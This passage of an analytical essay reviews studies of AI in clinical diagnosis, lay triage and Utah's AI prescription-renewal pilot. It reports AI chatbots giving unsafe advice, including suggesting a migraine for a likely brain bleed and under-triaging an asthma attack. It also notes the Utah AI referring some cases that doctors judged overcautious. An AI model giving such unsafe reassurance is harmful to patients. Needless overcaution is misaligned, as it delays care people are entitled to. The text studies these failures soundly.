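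Many of the doctors may never have seen an answer as good as those that scored 92% when the researchers tested GPT-4 alone. The researchers had refined their instructions for that test, while the doctors wrote their own questions, and more than a quarter of them had used GPT-4 at most once before. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the doctors saw equally good answers and made them worse.

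The scoring also favored thorough writing. Doctors earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for the findings that supported or opposed it, and for up to three next steps. The final diagnosis was worth at most two points, so a hurried doctor could name the right disease and still score badly. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already gathered and summarized the facts of each case.

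### A live assistant in Spain

A newer experiment tested doctors during consultations instead of on written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. The researchers randomized whether the doctor could see the suggestions in each consultation. The AI still produced suggestions when they were hidden, so the researchers could check how often doctors reached the same diagnosis on their own.

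| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the doctor's top three | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 57.0% | 47.8% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was right | 73 of 89 | 47 of 73 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 | 19 of 47 |

The assistant clearly helped doctors get the right diagnosis into their top three. The improvement in first diagnoses could be chance.

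When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it 57% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time. The difference of about 17 points is a better estimate of how far the AI misled doctors than the 57% figure, though the difference could be due to chance.

A doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion may still miss the right diagnosis. Doctors who could see the AI's suggestions listed the right diagnosis first in 79 consultations. Assuming their diagnosis was right whenever it matched a right suggestion, 73 of those 79 diagnoses matched one, which leaves only 6 right diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the AI was wrong. The same calculation gives 14 of 47 for doctors who couldn't see the suggestions. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a wrong suggestion can stop a doctor from reaching a diagnosis they would otherwise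 have found.

The assistant helped mainly in the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter doctors did slightly worse with it. The researchers defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors often got wrong, which would exaggerate this pattern. They had also chosen difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up, so the gain in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The researchers found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the AI alone, so the experiment supports giving AI to doctors but doesn't show whether patients need the doctor.

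### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice because the machine gave it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Few real systems are wrong that often, and no patient's care was at stake, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible to automation bias but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

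Doctors can also rely too much on an AI to flag every problem. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. In primary care, a doctor might similarly not think of a blood test because the AI's plan doesn't mention one. This matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors when Stanford researchers tested LLMs on real questions from primary care doctors.

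The fact that advice comes from an AI may only partly explain why doctors follow it when it is wrong. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that junior and non-specialist clinicians are more easily misled. An endoscopist can check a flagged spot on the bowel wall by looking at it, but a family doctor who wants to check a proposed diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning behind it.

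Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Ba Srada and colleagues describe an experiment in which 121 clinicians judged whether patients seen remotely had strep throat. Those who used an AI predicted the disease better than those who used a familiar scoring system, but they trusted the AI less and ordered more confirmatory tests for patients without the disease. The AI's advice was always right in this experiment, but the clinicians couldn't have known that, and a throat swab is a reasonable check when the tool is unfamiliar. Clinical officers in Kenya also often failed to follow good advice from AI Consult.

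A general warning to be skeptical can't fix both problems, because it may make doctors reject more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Doctors need a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and general training may not provide it. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from an LLM still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

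### Whether doctors lose their skills

Deskilling would make supervision worse over time, because doctors who rely on AI may lose the ability to notice its errors. The main evidence, which Sánchez reviews, is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centers that had introduced an AI to point out possible polyps on the screen. The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

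A drop of that size matters to patients, but the doctors may not have become less skilled. The patients in the second period may have been at lower risk, or doctors may have chosen different patients for procedures without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years, and a temporary loss of concentration is at least as plausible an explanation.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

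| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies used different measures. But the AI hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have depended on it. For the inexperienced doctors, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some deskilling.

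Neither study shows whether family doctors would become worse at diagnosis. If they did, this would weaken hybrid care, but autonomous AI care would have a similar problem, because doctors who no longer diagnose anyone would be poorly prepared to take over when the AI fails or a patient needs a person.

### When checking the AI helps

A doctor's review of an AI's answers reduces errors only if the doctor corrects more wrong answers than they make right answers wrong. This happens when *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* is the share of its right answers that the doctor makes wrong.

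Suppose the doctor corrects 30% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The same doctor prevents a net 12 errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time but adds a net 17 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The break-even error rate for the AI is *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*), or 6.25% in this example. At a 1% error rate, review would still be worthwhile if the errors the doctor caught were on average about seven times as harmful as the ones the doctor introduced.

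The essay is therefore right that review can harm patients once AI is good enough, but how good depends on the reviewer.

| Errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*w*) | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Few experiments report *c* and *w*, but some results allow a rough estimate. In the bird experiment, people raised the AI's score from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. The Spanish results look much worse for doctors. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and the doctors put the right diagnosis first in about 12% of those. They also failed to put the right diagnosis first in 18% of the consultations where the AI was right. At those rates, review would help only if the AI was wrong more than 60% of the time.

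The 461 urgent care visits in Los Angeles also suggest a high *w*. Graders judged 13.9% of the AI's recommendations and 20.7% of the doctors' final decisions inadequate or potentially harmful. To produce that difference, the doctors would have had to replace about 8% of the AI's acceptable recommendations with unacceptable ones if they corrected none of its errors, and about 13% if they corrected 30% of them.

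These estimates support the essay, but neither study tested a doctor whose job was to review a finished plan. The Spanish doctors received suggestions on the screen during a consultation, and nobody recorded whether the Los Angeles doctors had read the AI's advice. Doctors might spoil fewer right answers if they had to give a reason before changing a plan, and might catch more wrong ones if they had to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Researchers could test both ideas by randomly assigning doctors to different review procedures and reporting *c* and *w* for each.

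Doctors could also review only the cases the AI flags as uncertain. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 50 cases, including 6 of the errors. A doctor with the first set of rates who reviews only those 50 would correct about two errors and add about one, leaving 9 in total, compared with 27 if the doctor reviewed every case. This works only if the AI flags the cases where it is likely to be wrong. In the simulated headache consultations, LLMs rarely withheld a diagnosis even when most of the patient's history was missing.

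Doctors could also become worse at reviewing an AI's plans as the AI improves. The remaining errors would probably be harder to spot, and a doctor who finds one mistake in a thousand plans may stop looking carefully. In that case *c* would fall along with *e*, and review would become harmful sooner than the tables indicate.

### A doctor who reviews the plan afterwards

Google has tested a version of AMIE that separates questioning the patient from giving advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call it guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. A consultation has four steps:

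1. The AI questions the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to decide between them. A second AI component checks every reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient.
2. The AI summarizes the conversation and lets the patient correct it.
3. It writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
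4. A primary care doctor later reads the full transcript, the note and the draft message, edits the note or the message if necessary, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

The patient receives no individual advice until the doctor has approved it. Since the doctor doesn't have to be present, one doctor could supervise many conversations.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians in 60 scenarios played by actors. One group was primary care doctors with less than five years' experience, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice and pass their notes to a supervising doctor with at least five years' experience. g-AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans, and the decisions reached under supervision were also better.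 Supervising g-AMIE took less time than a full consultation had in earlier research.

Doctors don't normally question patients without telling them anything, so the rule favored g-AMIE. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of work. Since all three groups had supervisors, g-AMIE's lead doesn't show that supervision improved its plans.

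The design makes some of the AI's mistakes easier to catch. A supervisor who has the transcript can see that the AI never asked how suddenly a headache began, and can call the patient. But the design also shows the doctor a finished, well-written plan, which encourages automation bias. One of the notes the researchers reproduce failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. A busy supervisor could easily miss that omission, because nothing in the note is false. The design also resembles handing over work, an approach that did worse in the review by Liu and colleagues. Supervisors could read the transcript and form their own view before opening the AI's plan, though this would use up some of the time saved.

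### What supervision provides besides accuracy

All of these experiments measure whether the final answer is right, but a supervising doctor has other uses.

- Responsibility: a doctor who approves a plan has to answer for it, to the patient and possibly in court. In g-AMIE's design, the supervising doctor remains accountable for the decision.
- Examination: a doctor who sees the patient can add physical findings that the AI didn't have, though one who only reads the AI's notes can't.
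- A person to appeal to: a patient who thinks the AI has misunderstood or dismissed them can ask someone with the authority to change the decision.

The American Medical Association has a similar list, which according to Axios includes human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology. Stewardship is hard for an individual doctor. Sánchez describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice the pattern. To find such failures, someone has to audit the AI's results across thousands of patients, whether or not a doctor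 signs each decision.

The three benefits on the list also don't require a doctor to approve everything. A clinic could let the AI renew routine prescriptions, send patients who need an examination to a nurse or doctor, and give everyone the right to have a person reconsider a decision. This would avoid many needless overrides, but it would not help patients who don't realize that the AI has made a mistake, since they would have no reason to appeal.

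## Experiments and case reports on people who consult AI alone

Many people already ask AI about their health with no doctor checking the answer. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. People who consult AI alone must choose which facts to give it and decide what to do with the answer, usually without medical training.

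### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is the main test of how well people manage when they consult AI alone. It reports the Oxford experiment that Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject. The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults online in 2024 and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios.

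Three doctors wrote the scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

Three randomly assigned groups each used a different chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

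| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases.

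Much of the models' knowledge therefore never reached the participants' answers. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when given the full scenario, because they received an incomplete account or misread it. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in the final answers, because participants left out relevant conditions that the model had named.

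The second loss is partly due to the scoring, which did not penalize wrong conditions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of them were right. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A participant who copied down everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored much higher. But a real patient can't act on three diagnoses at once, and choosing among them is a large part of a doctor's job.

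For most patients, getting the right level of care matters more than naming the condition. The gap between the models and the participants was smaller on level of care, largely because the models were often wrong themselves. On their own, the models chose the right level an average of 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for participants. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

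### Two people with the same headache

In one scenario, bleeding around the brain gives a 20-year-old student a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints what two participants typed to GPT-4o about it.

The first person described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller. The second person described the same symptoms but added that the headache was their worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

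The first participant had left out the scenario's sudden onset. GPT-4o could have learned of it by asking how the headache began, but it didn't. Its advice was also poor for the symptoms it was given, since a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis. The answer was polite and fitted the message, so the participant had no obvious reason to doubt it. Sivanathan and colleagues had described almost the same failure in their invented case of the woman with the suitcase.

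Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes, and one gave a participant part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

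*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-made case the "preformulation gap." Doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study that the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford experiment, told The Star that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, because users shouldn't have to write the perfect question.

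### Whether imaginary symptoms explain the result

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reasonably object that the participants were relaying someone else's symptoms. A person who has just had the worst headache of their life would probably mention how it started, and a volunteer paid £2.25 has little reason to keep asking questions.

However, the control group was also reading about someone else's symptoms, and it named the right condition more often. The objection can explain why everyone scored badly, but it doesn't easily explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine. One possible reason is that health websites list the symptoms of each disease, so readers can recognize their own, whereas chatbot users have to think of theirs unprompted. Real patients would have the same difficulty. The comparison is partly dated because few searches in 2024 returned an AI-written summary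 and many now do.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the participant. These artificial users did better than people, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a problem for studies like Doctorina's, in which an LLM played every patient.

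### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing its triage, or how it decides how urgently a person needs care. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), focuses mainly on under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than a condition needs.

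Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 answers, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor. Three physicians had used published guidelines to set the right advice for each case: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

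ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too much care in 64.8% of answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home, but never sent any of them to an emergency department.

The 51.6% comes from only two emergencies. One was an asthma attack and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies at a reviewer's suggestion. The table shows how many answers were not urgent enough.

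| Emergency | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The headline figure mostly reflects how ChatGPT Health handled one case, a man with asthma. Across all six emergencies, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. A reviewer quoted in the study's *Peer Review File* made a similar point and added that the 16 variations rarely changed the answer, so the study hadn't really run 960 separate tests.

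ChatGPT Health responded badly to the case of a man who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his rescue inhaler four times without full relief. In the version with test results, it identified his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but downplayed it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool got textbook emergencies right but did poorly when the urgency depended on time.

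### What added context did

Including test results, which people asking from home seldom have, raised the tool's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because it recommended fewer needless appointments. For a young man with a sore throat, 13 of 16 answers based on symptoms alone advised more care than he needed. None did once the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count.

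More information did not always improve ChatGPT Health's triage. In the ketoacidosis case, all the under-triage occurred when it was given the laboratory results. It identified the condition as early or mild and sometimes concluded that treatment could wait. This finding may not apply to other patients because it comes from a single case, with only 16 answers per version.

A banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 answers to a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts when the message gave only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with two versions, the banner never appeared for ten of the 14 versions.

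Reassurance from friends and family made little difference in clear cases. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two levels of care, it raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of these answers were still acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important one.

### OpenAI's reply and a test of it

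OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions and that only a limited number of users had access so far.

The prompt did rule out such a conversation, because it told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters even if it would normally ask something first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were clearer than anything a real user would type, so the tool is unlikely to perform better in practice. That would follow if the tool never asked questions, but a good question could make up for an unclear message.

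In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters by giving the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and changing the wording of the message and the form of the answer. They couldn't include ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work.

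| Message and answer | Advice in acceptable range, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The models did slightly worse overall, and much worse on the emergencies, when they could answer freely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI's defense were right. In a smaller experiment with cases the team wrote itself, the models did better when they could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

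The 50% figure also makes the advice look worse than it was. All of those answers told the patient to get care the same day, but the scorers had to count this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no same-day option. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared. A doctor who checked 23 free-text answers, chosen to include many hard ones, rated 20 as clinically safe. For someone in the middle of an asthma attack, "see a doctor today" is still worse advice than "go to the emergency department", but it's considerably safer than "see a doctor within two days".

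The original 51.6% therefore describes one product in its first week, running on a small version of GPT-5 according to the researchers' log, and is not an estimate of how many emergencies chatbots miss in general. The replication doesn't show that chatbots reliably recognize emergencies either, because it also used single messages and never let a model ask a question and get an answer.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

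Newer models seem to make fewer dangerous triage errors when given a written account, but the tests use different cases, so their results can't be compared directly.

- *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found under-triage in about 6% of psychiatric emergencies.
- In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In high-risk cases the figures were 8% and 22%.
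- HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* is less encouraging. It reports that successive ChatGPT models have improved little at triage since GPT-4, and the best was right 74% of the time.

These studies measure only how well the models do with a prepared account. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with 2026 models, which would show how well people do when they use them. Rebecca Payne, a family doctor who co-wrote the Oxford study, argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. But better models could just as well have widened the gap between their own scores and their users' scores, if only their own rose.

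Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a larger, randomized trial in which people without medical training used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but no results seem to be public, and the models it tested will be old by now.

OpenAI told The Star that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Hua and colleagues tested when models ask such questions by revealing each patient's story to 11 models in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, just 33.5% of answers did only that, even after the models were told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The models often recommended care too early instead.

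In their example, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down, gave a long list of reasons to call 911, listed several less serious causes, and put its questions at the end. Each part is sensible, but a dizzy person could easily stop reading before the questions. The benchmark is strict, since an answer with both warnings and questions may serve the patient well. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified all the answers.

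A system can avoid much of the first loss by leading the interview. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of AI symptom interviews with real users, notes that the major consumer chatbots let the user lead and may suggest a diagnosis without first gathering more facts. The study's own AI produced more accurate lists of diagnoses than clinicians did. AMIE's results in Boston and K Health's in Los Angeles also suggest that patients can give an AI most of the information it needs if it asks.

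These systems don't prevent the second loss, which happens after the AI answers. In Boston and Los Angeles, a clinician then saw the patient and decided what to do. Patients who act on their own have to understand the advice, choose among the possibilities and judge how long they can wait. A more accurate diagnosis helps them only if they do this well.

### One poisoning and one diagnosis

Individual cases can show that a harm or benefit is possible. In 2025, the American doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in the hospital with bromide poisoning.

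The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry or cleaning, so the problem may again have been the failure to ask about the purpose. But the man may have asked something quite different.

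Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report of a case with a better outcome. After 17 doctors had failed to explain a boy's chronic pain, his mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it, and a neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. ChatGPT had the scan results to work from, however, and a specialist checked its suggestion.

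Neither story shows how often such things happen. Working that out would require counts of all the cases and of all the people who asked, which published stories don't provide. Suppose 10 million people consult a chatbot in a month, and it seriously harms 100 of them and finds a missed diagnosis for another 100. If the chatbot were ten times as dangerous, it would seriously harm 1,000 people, but journals and newspapers might still report only the two or three strangest cases.

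It's also hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The man might have found bromide through a search engine, and the 18th doctor might have recognized the boy's condition.

Some harms are much less likely to be reported. Doctors wrote up a case of bromide poisoning because it is so rare today, but a person who stays at home with chest pain after a chatbot's false reassurance may look like any other patient who came in late. The chatbot's role would come to light only if the patient survived and the doctor asked about it.

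Counting wrong answers doesn't show how many people are harmed, because some users ignore bad advice and others recover anyway. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews a study of ChatGPT in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 answers to incomplete health questions to be correct, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late. The earlier K Health study also didn't follow up the people who left with only its AI's list of possible conditions.

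## AI services already treating patients, and the rules they work under

The chatbots people consult at home can give advice but can't prescribe. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing an AI that renews prescriptions and is eventually meant to do so before any doctor reviews the case. Most other AI services that treat patients leave the decision to a clinician, partly because the law and insurers require one.

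### How Utah's program works

American law lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for an individual company for a limited time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the company's industry.

Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39, signed its contract with Utah in October 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. For 12 months, the state's licensing division won't penalize Doctronic for letting its AI authorize prescription renewals, as long as the company keeps to the contract. It also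 won't discipline doctors for lending their names to renewals decided by the AI, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient. The first term was due to end in late October 2026, and the state can extend it once by up to a year.

The AI may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The list includes blood pressure drugs, statins, antidepressants, birth control pills, diabetes tablets and some blood thinners. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, and controlled substances and injections are off the list. A renewal takes five steps:

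1. The patient creates an account, and an outside company confirms their identity.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
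5. The AI either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI issues renewals autonomously, and a doctor reviews each one afterward. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

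According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the program was still in its first phase after seven months, so all results published by then concerned hybrid care. The article describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but under the contract doctors would review all 1,000 patients' renewals in that phase.

### The first results

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* into numbers per 100 requests.

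| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a doctor | 28 | 19 | 9 (thought the AI too cautious) |

When the first doctor wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that 97% of the renewals the AI had recommended got approval from at least one of the two doctors, which leaves about two of the 72 that neither approved.

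The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first doctor had disagreed with the AI. Their reviews could raise the rate but never lower it. They would probably have questioned some of the 66 approvals if they had reviewed those too. The first doctor's 91% is the fairer figure. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told its medical board that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

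The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer would see a clean history and approve the blood thinner.

The state also needs to know what happened to the patients. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

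A few hundred patients are too few to show that the system is safe. If 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of renewals. Over a million renewals, that would be 12,000 cases. Completing the second phase without serious harm would lower the upper limit to about 0.24%, but only if Doctronic learned of every patient who was harmed, and someone who has a bleed may go to a hospital and never tell the company.

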